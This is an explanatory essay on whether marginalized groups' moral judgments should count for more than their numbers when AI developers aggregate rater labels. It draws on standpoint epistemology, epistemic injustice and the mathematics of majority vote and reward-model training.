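# Whether the moral testimony of marginalized groups should count for more than their numbers

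## The problem of the outvoted group

Developers of AI systems often decide how a system should behave by combining judgments from many people. When the people disagree, a small group can be outvoted on the matters that concern it most, such as what insults or harms its members. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that the moral testimony of marginalized groups should then count for more than their numbers. Marginalized groups are people whom social power puts at a disadvantage because of a position they share, and their moral testimony consists of statements, offered for others to believe, that something is right, wrong, unjust or harmful. The case for extra weight draws on standpoint epistemology, a body of philosophy about who is well placed to know, and on work about epistemic injustice, which concerns who gets believed. Critics would rather include such groups without deferring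 to them, give weight to whoever has most at stake, or count everyone the same.

In a hypothetical case, a user tells a chatbot that she uses a wheelchair and has just started a new job. The chatbot replies that it is so sorry for all she has to go through, and that she is an inspiration for getting out of the house at all. The company behind the chatbot shows the exchange to one hundred raters, people it pays to judge model answers for use in training, and asks them whether the reply is wrong. All ten disabled raters say yes, while most of the other ninety say no because they see the reply as kind.

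The disagreement in this case is sharper than the one researchers have measured. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to score social media comments for ableism on a ten-point scale. For comments the researchers had classed as ableist (demeaning to disabled people, sometimes through pity or praise), the mean score was 7.15 among disabled raters and 6.19 among non-disabled raters. The gap is real but much smaller than a unanimous yes against a no. One disabled participant wrote that most disabled people "do not want pity or words of unwanted encouragement" for everyday things like buying groceries, and *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) reports the same dislike of pity among disabled people in India.

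Disabled raters also disagree with one another. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked 110 disabled people to mark subtle ableism in short stories about characters who shared their kind of disability. On a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement within the seven disability groups ranged from 0.175 to 0.396. The example of ten unanimous raters is therefore a simplification that makes the case for giving them extra weight look stronger than it is.

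### How raters' judgments shape a model

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how judgments like these, recorded as raters' labels, go into training data, supply the reward signal during training, and serve as the standard in later tests.

The reward route needs some explaining, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lay it out. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such picks, developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every reply a score r. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

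P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

Raters are no longer the only influence on a model's values. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that paid workers help with preference selection and safety evaluation for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, and that it also trains the models towards a written constitution. Writing principles down is another way for developers to decide which values a system will be trained or instructed to follow, and it doesn't end the disagreement. As Oesterling and colleagues point out, anyone who clarifies a vague principle has to choose whose understanding of it to adopt.

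### What majority vote and averaging do to the ten

In the simplest case, all ninety say no. Under majority vote the reply goes into the dataset as "not wrong", with no record that ten people disagreed. The label would change only if at least 41 of the ninety joined them. Real panels are often much smaller, and three raters per item is common. If the company draws three people at random from this pool, about 73% of panels will have no disabled member, and fewer than 3% will have the two needed for a majority.

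Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, noted that dataset builders typically removed minority labels before publication, so models trained on the data could not learn from them. Keeping the labels may not be enough. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one model on the majority labels, another on the full spread of labels, and a third with a separate output for each frequent rater. On posts where the raters had disagreed, all three models matched the majority label about 70% of the time. The third model averaged its separate outputs at the end, which may have removed whatever it had learned about dissenters. All three were small text classifiers, and Muhumuza and colleagues only hypothesize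 that the result extends to chatbot reward models.

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) note in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that majority rule can eliminate a minority's input completely, while averaging only weakens it. With the scores that Phutane and colleagues found, ninety non-disabled raters would average 6.19. Adding ten disabled raters at 7.15 would raise the average by about a tenth of a point, to 6.29.

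Reward training starts out like averaging and can end up close to majority rule. Suppose the hundred raters choose between the pitying reply and a plain, practical one, and split ninety to ten. The fitted scores then differ by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The ten still affect the scores at this stage, since a more lopsided split would have produced a bigger gap. But the developers then train the chatbot to maximize its score, minus a penalty of strength τ for departing from the starting model. At the optimum, this multiplies the starting odds of the pitying reply by 9^(1/τ). If the two replies were equally likely at the start and τ is 1, the plain reply still appears one time in ten. It appears one time in 82 at τ = 0.5, and less than once in three billion at τ = 0.1.

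The reward model receives the prompt and the reply but not the rater's identity, and each comparison records which reply the rater preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward training under these conditions ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. With only two options, this is majority rule. Suppose each of the ninety gains 1 unit of satisfaction from the pitying reply and each of the ten loses 20. The total is 90 − 200 = −110, but the comparisons still favour that reply ninety to ten.

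*The Sign Estimator* (2025) reports a related result, that standard training discounts strong preferences relative to weak ones when raters choose more consistently the more strongly they feel. With more than two options, Borda count can go against majorities too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists that danger alongside "minority erasure", in which rare but important preferences are smoothed away.

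### The 2021 objection

In 2021 Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model that answered moral questions from the public. Three crowd workers checked each example in its training data, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) replied that averaging suits questions whose answers anyone can check. In a contest Francis Galton reported in 1907, for example, people guessed the weight of an ox, and the mean of their guesses was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues argued that treating morality the same way is a category error. A model trained on crowd judgments could, for instance, inherit prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. They added that moral views improve through dissent and debate, and that a model built from the opinions of one moment leaves no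 room for either.

Delphi is now part of the field's history, but majority vote is still the typical way to resolve disagreement between raters, according to Oesterling and colleagues. But the objection weakens the case for following the majority more than it supports the minority. If nothing in morality corresponds to the weight of the ox, it is hard to say what the ten disabled raters' judgments could be closer to than those of the other ninety. Talat and colleagues themselves call discrimination against Roma people unethical even where most people accept it, so they too need some standard by which a majority can be wrong.

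### Being few and being marginalized

The ten raters with disabilities lose because there are few of them in the pool. This is separate from the fact that they live in a society arranged around people without disabilities. A numerical minority is any group that loses the count on a given question, whatever its social position, so a marginalized group may or may not be one.

Under apartheid, Black South Africans were most of the country's population but could not vote for the parliament that ruled them. White South Africans, about a fifth of the population or less, held nearly all the power. The pass laws controlled where Black people could live and work. In a random poll of South Africans in 1970 on whether these laws were unjust, the marginalized group would presumably have won without extra weight. White South Africans would have been the outvoted group on a matter that affected them closely,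 and their small numbers would not have entitled them to count for more.

Which groups are in the minority also depends on whom the company recruits. If a firm hired its raters only in the white suburbs of Johannesburg, most South Africans' views would be outvoted. Disabled people make up about a sixth of the world's population, by the figure that Phutane and colleagues use, so a representative panel of one hundred would include sixteen or seventeen of them rather than ten. Better sampling would correct that shortfall without giving anyone's judgment extra weight, but it would not change the result in the hundred-rater case.

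The posts that Muhumuza and colleagues studied came without information about the raters' backgrounds, so the outvoted rater in a two-to-one split might have belonged to the group the post could harm, or might have misread the post.

### Three reasons for extra weight

The ten might deserve more than a tenth of the say because perhaps they know better. They have received this sort of pity and have had reason to think about it. Fazelpour and Fleisher complain on these grounds that majority voting can disregard the people who are "potentially most knowledgeable". They also warn that belonging to a marginalized group is not the same as having a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of social power that people work out from the lives of that group.

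Perhaps others have believed the outvoted group too little. If prejudice leads people to hear a disabled person's complaint as oversensitivity, they give it less credit than it deserves, a wrong that philosophers call testimonial injustice. This can happen even when an anonymous tally counts every label once, because somebody may already have decided which raters are reliable enough to keep. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that a high agreement score requires dropping the raters or labels that diverge.

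An outvoted group may simply have more to lose than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

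The appeals to better knowledge and to past disbelief concern how much a person's judgment tells everyone else about whether the reply is wrong, but the appeal to stakes doesn't depend on such evidence. Suppose someone showed that the ten are no better than anybody else at recognizing a wrongful reply. The argument from better knowledge would fail, and the argument from disbelief would support only a demand for the same credit that others get. The low-income students' claim would be unaffected, because they need no special insight into college advice to have more riding on it. Conversely, a scholar who has spent decades studying how disabled people live might judge the pitying reply very well and have nothing to lose by it. It therefore helps to distinguish a judgment's reliability weight, which depends on how likely the person is to be right, from its stakes weight, which depends on how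 much the decision affects the person. "They are the ones it happens to" can support either, and people who say it often don't make clear which they mean.

### What "access to moral facts" assumes

Writers sometimes express the claim that the ten know better by saying that marginalized people have better access to moral facts. This assumes that the wrongness of the pitying reply does not depend on what the raters or most people think of it, that people can discover such facts, and that social position affects how well they do so. Someone could accept the first assumption and doubt the other two. If wrongness were only what most members of a society disapprove of, the ten could not be right while the majority disagreed, though the majority might later come to share their view.

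A person who denies that there are moral facts can still keep most of the argument by appealing to better-informed judgment or to coherence instead. The ten may know ordinary facts about how often such replies come, how they feel after the hundredth time, and what tends to follow when an employer thinks the same way. As for coherence, many of the ninety would resent the same pity from a stranger, and might change their answer if they noticed this. Either appeal gives a reason to weigh the ten more heavily without assuming that they detect moral facts. But neither would help if the ninety learned everything the ten know, removed every inconsistency from their own views, and still saw nothing wrong with the reply. A believer in moral facts could say that the ninety were still mistaken, while a person who denies such facts could say only that the two groups care about different things. That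 person would need a reason other than evidence, such as the stakes, for siding with the ten.

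## The argument that marginalized people often know more

Standpoint theory is the main source of the idea that the ten disabled raters could judge the chatbot's pitying reply better than the other ninety. It goes back to a story about a master and a bondsman that the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel published in 1807. The MIT philosopher Rachel Fraser picks out two ideas from the story in Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Rachel Fraser*. The bondsman has to keep track of the master's wants as well as his own, while the master can ignore the bondsman's point of view. The bondsman also makes the things the master uses, so he understands how they work and the master doesn't.

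Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and, in the 1920s, Georg Lukács applied this to class. By Fraser's account, Lukács thought that workers lived with a contradiction their employers had no need to notice. On the market, labour was a commodity like any other, but workers also knew it as something they did with their own bodies, and this tension pushed them to develop a better theory of society. In 1983 the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock argued that women's work, especially cleaning and childcare, could be the starting point for a similar insight into male power. In 1986 the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about the "outsider within", such as a Black woman who worked as a servant in a white family's home and saw the family's life up close but never belonged to it.

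The philosopher Sandra Harding turned these ideas into advice for researchers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, she held that research starting from women's lives would give a less distorted account of the whole social order, including men's lives. Her view is about where inquiry should begin, and it doesn't settle whose answer to accept when people disagree, which a company with a hundred conflicting labels has to decide.

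### Three theses

Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (2023) divides the theory into three theses. The situated knowledge thesis holds that social position shapes what people are likely to experience, and so what they are in a position to know. In an example from Terri Elliot, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another sees a flight of stairs and no ramp for her wheelchair. This thesis alone doesn't imply that any group knows more than another, since landlords, for example, also know things that tenants don't.

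The epistemic advantage thesis is that marginalized people tend to be better placed than others to know about their own marginalization. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists the questions the thesis covers: whether an event is an instance of oppression, what oppression is like, what causes it and how to resist it.

The achievement thesis holds that people have to earn a standpoint through shared critical reflection and struggle. The philosopher Alison Wylie stressed this in a 2003 essay, against critics who thought standpoint theory meant that members of oppressed groups automatically know better. Tilton (2024) notes in *That's Above My Paygrade* that if this knowledge were automatic, it would be impossible to explain why some marginalized people sincerely accept the ideology that oppresses them.

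Toole makes "better placed" more exact by borrowing from work on disagreement. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they have been right equally often when they disagreed in the past, they are epistemic peers on this question, meaning they are equally likely to be right. If one has drunk too much wine or never looked at the bill, they are not peers. For Toole, a person has an epistemic advantage when she is more likely to be right, either because she has more evidence or because she reasons better with it.

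Someone may have more evidence than others but reason worse from it, so extra evidence makes a person more reliable only if nothing else gets worse. Any weight given to testimony for its reliability has to reflect both the evidence and the reasoning.

### Where the advantage might come from

The most straightforward reason marginalized people might know more is that they have more evidence. A wheelchair user may have heard remarks like the chatbot's hundreds of times, from strangers, colleagues and doctors, and can compare them. She probably also knows other disabled people and has heard their stories, and Cardiff University counts access to such networks as a separate reason to expect an advantage. Toole imagines a planner without a disability who is hired to make a city block accessible. The planner is the official expert, but someone who gets around the city in a wheelchair would know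 about obstacles the planner has never had to notice.

People also have a strong motive to understand what can hurt them. A manager who talks down to a disabled employee may never realize it, and loses little by not knowing. The employee has to work out whether the manager is awkward or thinks she can't do the job, because her next promotion may depend on it. But the same vulnerability can give people a reason to avoid the question, since it is painful to conclude that colleagues think less of you than they show. Lidal Dror, a philosopher whose work Toole draws on, accepts that marginalized people may have some motivational disadvantages too.

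Marginalized people can also know more because they understand both the dominant view and their own, which W. E. B. Du Bois called "double consciousness" in 1903. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Māori, who had to learn English to survive the colonization of New Zealand, while the colonizers could manage without learning Māori. In the chatbot case, the ten have probably had much more practice at recognizing the kindness that the ninety see in the reply than the ninety have had at seeing what the ten see.

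In the interview with Fraser, Sophie Gibert objected that the master has free time because the bondsman does the work, and may use it to read, write or build a nation, and so learn things the bondsman never will. Fraser replied that much depends on whether the master's concepts are sound. Chemists who explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, could not have understood fire however much time and money they had. Some standpoint theorists think dominant ideas about society are just as flawed. That is a strong claim, and someone could accept it about pity towards disabled people without accepting it about everything else the ninety believe.

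Groups also develop concepts that their members lacked as individuals. In consciousness-raising, people meet, compare their experiences and name the patterns they find. Toole's example is colorism, the preference for lighter over darker skin. A person who has the concept is more likely to notice that light-skinned Black actresses get more roles and appear on more magazine covers than dark-skinned ones. Outsiders can learn a concept from an article or a conversation, so this part of the advantage should shrink as the concept spreads. Toole doubts that it disappears, because someone may know what "sexual harassment" means and still see a case of it as harmless flirting.

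Walter and Mossner (2026) say in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* that philosophers have paid too little attention to emotion as a source of this knowledge. They discuss what the philosopher Alison Jaggar called "outlaw emotions", such as the unease a woman feels at a sexist compliment when she believes she ought to feel flattered. Her unease is a sign that something is wrong, and she may feel it well before she can say what. A disabled person who grew up believing that she should be grateful for sympathy might likewise notice that it makes her feel small. Emotions can also mislead, as Walter and Mossner accept. White supremacists may feel ridiculed and excluded in an integrated society, but that doesn't mean anyone is oppressing them.

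### A model of a group whose evidence others ignore

These explanations depend on what marginalized people live through and how they think about it. *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (Wu, 2022) found that a group can gain an advantage simply because others ignore its evidence.

Wu simulated communities of 3 to 18 agents who had to find out which of two options worked better. Option A succeeds half the time, and every agent knows this. Option B succeeds either more or less often than that, and the agents don't know which. In fact B is better. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, agents whose belief is above 0.5 try B and the rest use A. They then share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time if it is the better option and 40% if it is the worse one. An agent who is 70% confident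 in B and sees it succeed once will move to

P(B is better | success) = (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78

A single unlucky result can have a lasting effect. An agent who is 0.55 confident that B is better drops to about 0.45 after seeing B fail once, and switches to A. The agents already know how often A works, so using it teaches them nothing about B. An agent who has switched can recover only by learning from somebody who is still trying B.

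Wu then divided the agents into two groups. Marginalized agents learned from everyone's results, while dominant agents learned only from one another's. Over 10,000 runs for each combination of settings, the marginalized agents found the truth more often and faster than the dominant agents, and chose the better option more often along the way. They also found the truth more often than agents in a community where everyone learned from everyone, except on easy problems that took only a few rounds. When all evidence reaches everybody, a run of bad luck can make the whole community abandon B at once. The dominant agents had less evidence and took longer to settle on an option, so B stayed in use longer and the marginalized agents could learn from the extra trials. The community as a whole did worse than it would have with full sharing.

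In a version where dominant agents discounted the evidence instead of ignoring it, both groups always ended up with the same belief, and the only difference was that the marginalized agents reached it sooner.

The advantage in this model comes entirely from the one-way flow of evidence. Wu notes in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that industrial scientists who read academic research but keep their own results secret are in the same position as the marginalized agents, though they aren't oppressed. Kevin Zollman, whose earlier model Wu adapted, replies that the result doesn't apply where marginalized people can't access the dominant group's evidence, for example because schools exclude them. In *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, Dyck used a related model to show that a dominant group can gain the advantage when its members give one another too much credibility.

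The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as success. That assumption is harmless when doctors are testing whether a drug works, but the hundred raters disagree about whether the chatbot's reply was a success. The model could help explain how the ten come to know more about the effects of pity, but not how they would know that offering it is wrong. If the ninety started using the ten's evidence, the ten would lose their advantage, because both groups would be learning from the same results.

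### Membership and standpoint

Toole thinks earlier writers often confused two claims. One is that a marginalized social location brings advantages, such as more evidence and habits of noticing. The other is that a standpoint brings a deeper kind of knowledge, which Toole calls epistemic privilege. Consciousness-raising produces a standpoint roughly as medical training produces a doctor, by giving people finer concepts and practice in drawing conclusions with them. On this account, membership in a marginalized group is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a standpoint, because someone can live with oppression for decades without examining it, and an outsider can learn about it from testimony and observation and then join the critical work.

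Toole's model case is the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists active from about 1974 to 1980. Their 1977 statement pointed out failings in both the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist movement.

This distinction creates a problem for the company with the hundred raters. It presumably found its ten disabled raters by asking about disability on a form. The answers identify people who are likely to have more evidence, but they don't show who has thought critically about that evidence with others. A non-disabled woman who has spent years in the disability rights movement might have the standpoint, but she would be among the ninety other raters. To give standpoints extra weight, the company would need a way to recognize them, and Toole concedes that this problem is unsolved.

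Fraser thinks the difficulty is fundamental. Anyone can check whether a person went to medical school without knowing which patients have cancer. But if the only test for a standpoint is whether a person gives the right answers about oppression, the company would have to know those answers before it could choose its experts. Fraser also complains that people sometimes use the achievement thesis to explain away awkward evidence. Gender is a poor predictor of views on abortion, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that the pro-choice view is correct and that women have special insight into patriarchy. A defender can always answer that women who oppose abortion haven't achieved the standpoint. Fraser thinks standpoint theory works better as an explanation once people already have reason to believe that a group saw what others missed, but the company has to set its weights in advance.

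### Whether outsiders could learn the same things

If outsiders could come to know as much as the ten, the company could teach its other raters without changing anyone's weight. Dror argued in 2023 that outsiders could, with one exception. Marginalized people tend to have more relevant evidence and a stronger motive to understand it, but other people could in principle acquire both.

As Walter and Mossner relate, Dror imagines Jane, a white activist who knows practically every descriptive fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States but doesn't know how it feels to live there as a Black person. Dror thinks this experience would add little to her understanding of how racism works, because claims about oppression are mostly about how people and institutions treat others, and those facts don't depend on anyone's feelings. Dror even suggests that historians and social scientists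 may be best placed to understand it. The exception is claims that are true partly because of what somebody experiences.

Walter and Mossner think that the exception covers far more than Dror allows. Under European Union law, sexual behaviour counts as harassment only if it is intimidating, degrading, offensive or something similar, and they argue that this depends partly on how people do or could experience it. They hold the same about exclusion, silencing and dismissal. They also doubt that someone like Jane could apply what she knows to new cases. Suppose a man has learned from women's testimony that groping and catcalling are harassment. He then sees another man's gaze rest on a woman's chest for a moment too long, which isn't on his list. He adds it, then overhears a man telling a woman she should use her nice smile more often, which isn't on his list either. Because new cases never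 run out, Walter and Mossner conclude that outsiders will always miss some that people with the relevant experience would recognize, and that outsiders cannot, even in principle, acquire all of this knowledge.

The last step is hard to accept. The failure of checklists doesn't show that outsiders can't learn, because people often learn to recognize patterns that nobody can reduce to a checklist, as art dealers do with forgeries. Insiders also have to generalize from a limited number of cases, and Walter and Mossner grant that insiders can disagree about whether a remark is a microaggression, a small everyday slight. But the example makes it doubtful that a short training course would bring the ninety up to the level of the ten.

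Walter and Mossner consider the practical difference between the two positions negligible. None of the ninety is Jane, and Dror accepts that outsiders may need a lot of time and effort to catch up. A contingent advantage would therefore be enough to support some reliability weight.

Dror's exception gives disabled raters a different kind of authority. If a reply is demeaning partly because of how disabled people experience it, their reactions are both evidence that it is demeaning and part of what makes it so. Even an expert who knew everything else about disability would have to find out what those reactions were.

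### Moral knowledge in general

Lukács was trying to understand capitalism and, as Fraser remarks, would probably have dismissed the idea of moral knowledge as a bourgeois delusion. Many later feminists were more willing to appeal to justice and equality. Dular (2024), in *Standpoint Moral Epistemology*, goes further and argues that marginalized people have an advantage in moral knowledge overall, including knowledge of moral facts unrelated to systems of domination.

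Dular argues that marginalized people are more likely to have several skills that moral knowledge requires. They tend to have better access to evidence and to be better at telling which considerations are morally relevant, judging how much each one matters, and using moral concepts. In the chatbot case, someone with these skills would know what repeated pity does to people. She would see that the user's wheelchair is irrelevant to congratulating her on a new job, and would have a sense of how far a kind intention excuses the reply. She would also have a concept of condescension that covers praise as well as insults.

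However, skills that people learn from one kind of oppression may not carry over to another. The Combahee River Collective had to point out the failings of two movements whose own members knew oppression well. If living with sexism improved people's moral judgment in general, the white women who led feminist groups should have noticed sooner what those groups failed to offer Black women. A few such cases can't refute Dular's thesis, which is only that marginalized people are more likely to have the skills, but they do suggest that the advantage is smaller on questions further from the group's own situation.

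Other philosophers, such as Pearlman and Williams, make the weaker claim that members of marginalized groups have greater expertise about their experiences as members of those groups. Chamberlain (2024), who discusses them in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, takes this to support the view that marginalization can bring some moral advantage. That view is much weaker than the claim that marginalization brings an advantage in moral knowledge overall.

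### A ladder of claims

When the ten call the chatbot's reply wrong, they could be making any of four claims, which need progressively more support:

1. People say this sort of thing to me all the time, and it makes me feel like a child.
2. The reply wronged the user.
3. The wrong is serious enough that the chatbot should stop offering this kind of sympathy, even though some users want it.
4. Respecting people's independence matters more than comforting them.

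The argument that marginalized people often know more is strongest about what happened to them and what it was like. Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, argues that people who have suffered a wrong also understand what it means to go on living as someone who suffered it. Historians' knowledge is essential for understanding the Holocaust, but their accounts could not simply replace survivors' testimony. Vanello doesn't claim that this makes survivors better judges in general. Even one person's direct experience of pity, for example, can't show how common pity is or why people offer it. Those questions call for surveys and other research.

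The ten also need a moral premise to conclude that the reply wronged the user, for instance that nobody should treat a competent adult as pitiable for doing ordinary things. Fraser distinguishes basic moral knowledge, which concerns such principles, from derivative moral knowledge, which comes from applying them to the facts. Women may be no better than men at knowing that people should relate to one another as equals, but still be better at spotting when they don't. Someone who has been pregnant may appreciate how gruelling it is, which bears on the ethics of abortion even if her principles match everyone else's. If the ninety share the premise about pity, the ten may just be better at seeing that the reply violates it.

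Fraser points out that the campaign against sexual harassment could win over people with no feminist commitments because many of them already believed that nobody should have to put up with demeaning treatment at work. Knowing more facts may not help when the premise is in dispute. Leah Pierson brought up the argument over transgender athletes, and Fraser agreed that the two sides don't share enough assumptions to settle it this way.

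Support weakens further when the ten say how serious the wrong is compared with other goods. A rule against pity would spare the woman with the new job, but a man who has just lost a leg in an accident and wants sympathy might find the reply cold. Comparing these outcomes requires knowing what both users stand to gain or lose, and the ten may know much more about people like her than about people like him. If Dular is right that marginalized people are better at judging how much a consideration matters, the ten would have an advantage here as well. But someone with long experience of one harm might weigh it accurately, or might overrate it because it is the one she knows, and more evidence about that harm doesn't show which.

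The argument is weakest when applied to general principles. Someone can know a great deal about pity without knowing how independence ranks against comfort. Fraser observes that when oppressed groups change a society's moral views, they tend to do it by extending principles that others already hold. This is strong evidence that they apply principles well, but much weaker evidence that they choose them well. Claiming that they have an advantage in choosing principles would require a thesis as broad as Dular's.

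Ashton's *Relativising Epistemic Advantage* argues that standpoint theory is unavoidably relativist because it leaves no neutral way to decide between standpoints. If so, the company would have to adopt somebody's standards before it could call the ten more reliable. Fraser responds to a similar worry by arguing that all checking relies on assumptions. Someone who measures two books with a ruler, for example, assumes that the ruler doesn't shrink between measurements. This response works well for claims about particular wrongs, where people often share the assumptions they need, but less well for general principles, where the assumption that would settle a dispute is often itself disputed.

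Developers ask for judgments on different rungs of this ladder. Whether a particular reply demeans disabled people is close to what the ten know best. A written constitution for an AI system has to set priorities among considerations, and the argument from better knowledge is much weaker there. The single label in the hundred-rater case mixes these kinds of judgment. One rater may mark the reply as wrong because it is humiliating, and another because she thinks chatbots should never offer unrequested sympathy. A company that counted the ten's labels three times would triple the weight of both opinions.

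It could instead ask raters whether the reply would demean someone in their position and, separately, whether chatbots should avoid such replies even if some users then miss out on comfort. It could then give extra weight only to the answers to the first question. But the reward model would still apply what it learned from those answers to new conversations, so the extra weight could also make the chatbot colder towards the man who has just lost his leg.

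## The argument that marginalized people are believed too little

Suppose the company asks some of the ninety about the split, and one of them answers that disabled people take offence at everything, so he wouldn't read much into their labels. He may accept that the ten have met far more pity than he has, but he assumes that being disabled makes them bad judges of it. A complaint about testimonial injustice like this doesn't require the ten to know more than anyone else, because people who deserve only the ordinary amount of credit can still get less.

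### Prejudice and credibility

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) takes a central case from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, a young Black man named Tom Robinson stands trial for raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, which Robinson could not have done because he lost the use of his left arm in a childhood accident. The prosecutor asks why he used to do odd jobs for her without pay, and Robinson says he felt sorry for her. This honest answer ruins his case, because the white jurors cannot tolerate a Black man's pity for a white person. They convict him, and Fricker stresses that they sincerely believe he is guilty because prejudice has distorted their reading of the evidence.

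Robinson suffers what Fricker calls a credibility deficit, since the jurors trust his word less than the evidence warrants. In the central kind of testimonial injustice, the deficit comes from identity prejudice, which is prejudice against people for a feature of their social identity, such as race or gender. The jurors miss the truth, and they also wrong Robinson as a knower, someone able to tell others what happened. He would face the same prejudice at work, at school and in politics, which makes the injustice systematic. Referees at a science journal who dismiss everyone using a certain research method also commit testimonial injustice, but it is incidental because those scientists don't face the same prejudice in the rest of their lives.

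A listener can dismiss a speaker kindly. In the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of murder, and the victim's father tells her that "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". Fricker thinks the father may sincerely want to help a distressed young woman. One of the ninety could dismiss the ten just as gently, by saying that life must be hard for them and that anyone in their position would be touchy.

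Some credibility deficits are only mistakes. In another of Fricker's examples, an ethicist looks up a man she has met, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little credit to his views on ethics, not knowing that he is a medical ethicist. Her mistake does not come from prejudice, so on Fricker's account she does him no testimonial injustice, even if her search was careless.

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) describe a real case in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*. After Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to a polluted river, residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. Laboratory tests could prove the residents right, but no such test exists for the claim that a chatbot's sympathy is demeaning, so it is harder to show that people have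 believed the ten too little.

### An experience without a name

People can also go unheard because nobody has a word for what happened to them. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells the story of Carmita Wood, a Black single mother who worked in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University. A promotion brought her into regular contact with a professor who brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and made sexual gestures in front of her. The stress left her with chronic pain in her arm. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and resigned in 1974.

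When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left her job, and she could say only that her reasons were personal. The New York Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, who belonged to a feminist consciousness-raising group. Every woman in the group had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting, and when they needed a name for the problem to put in the advertisement, someone suggested "sexual harassment".

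Wood's failure to make the official understand is Fricker's main example of hermeneutical injustice. Someone suffers this injustice when she can't make an important experience intelligible to herself or to others, in significant part because her group has had too little role in forming society's shared concepts. Several commentators doubt that Wood failed to understand her own experience, since she chose to take it to a feminist group. Clanchy therefore bases the case on the official's failure to understand. Clanchy also notes that the idea is older than Fricker's term. In 1892 the Black feminist Anna Julia Cooper blamed white men's dominance of intellectual life for inaccurate accounts of Black women's condition.

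Labelling forms can have the same gap. Suppose the company's form offers only "insulting", "threatening" and "acceptable". A disabled rater who finds the reply's kindness demeaning can't say so on this form. If she settles for "acceptable" and the company triples the weight of her rating, it gives extra weight to a view she doesn't hold.

Kay and colleagues see a high risk of hermeneutical injustice when dominant groups alone write the rules of value alignment, the process of fitting an AI system's behaviour to chosen values. They illustrate what developers can miss with the image generator Midjourney's group selfies from different periods of history, in which Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors all wore the same broad American grin. They argue that cultural misunderstandings like this can get past developers' safety mechanisms and the raters whose preferences shape a model. They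 recommend involving a diverse and representative sample of the public.

A small group would still be a minority in a representative sample, but numbers matter less when people are deciding what to ask. One woman's suggestion at Farley's meeting gave everyone a term they could use. Similarly, if a single disabled rater persuaded the company to add "patronizing" to the form, all hundred raters could use that label. Hermeneutical injustice is therefore a strong reason to involve marginalized groups in writing the questions and rules, but a much weaker reason to give their answers extra weight.

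### Speakers who hold back

In 2011 the philosopher Kristie Dotson described two ways audiences silence members of oppressed groups. In testimonial quieting, the audience doesn't recognize the speaker as someone who knows anything. In testimonial smothering, the speaker cuts her own testimony short because the audience will probably misunderstand it in a way that could do harm. Warman's *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* (2021) suggests that smothering may help explain why some patients don't tell clinicians about domestic violence. Joly Chock and Matheson's *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* argues that a speaker who smothers her testimony is being paternalistic, since she limits what her listeners can find out, for their own benefit and without consulting them.

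A disabled rater might mark the pitying reply as acceptable because she expects the company to drop raters who disagree too often, or because she is tired of hearing that she is oversensitive. Suppose four of the ten do this. The company sees six objections and four approvals, although all ten object. Tripling the group's weight gives 18 objections and 12 approvals, so the false approvals are tripled along with the honest objections.

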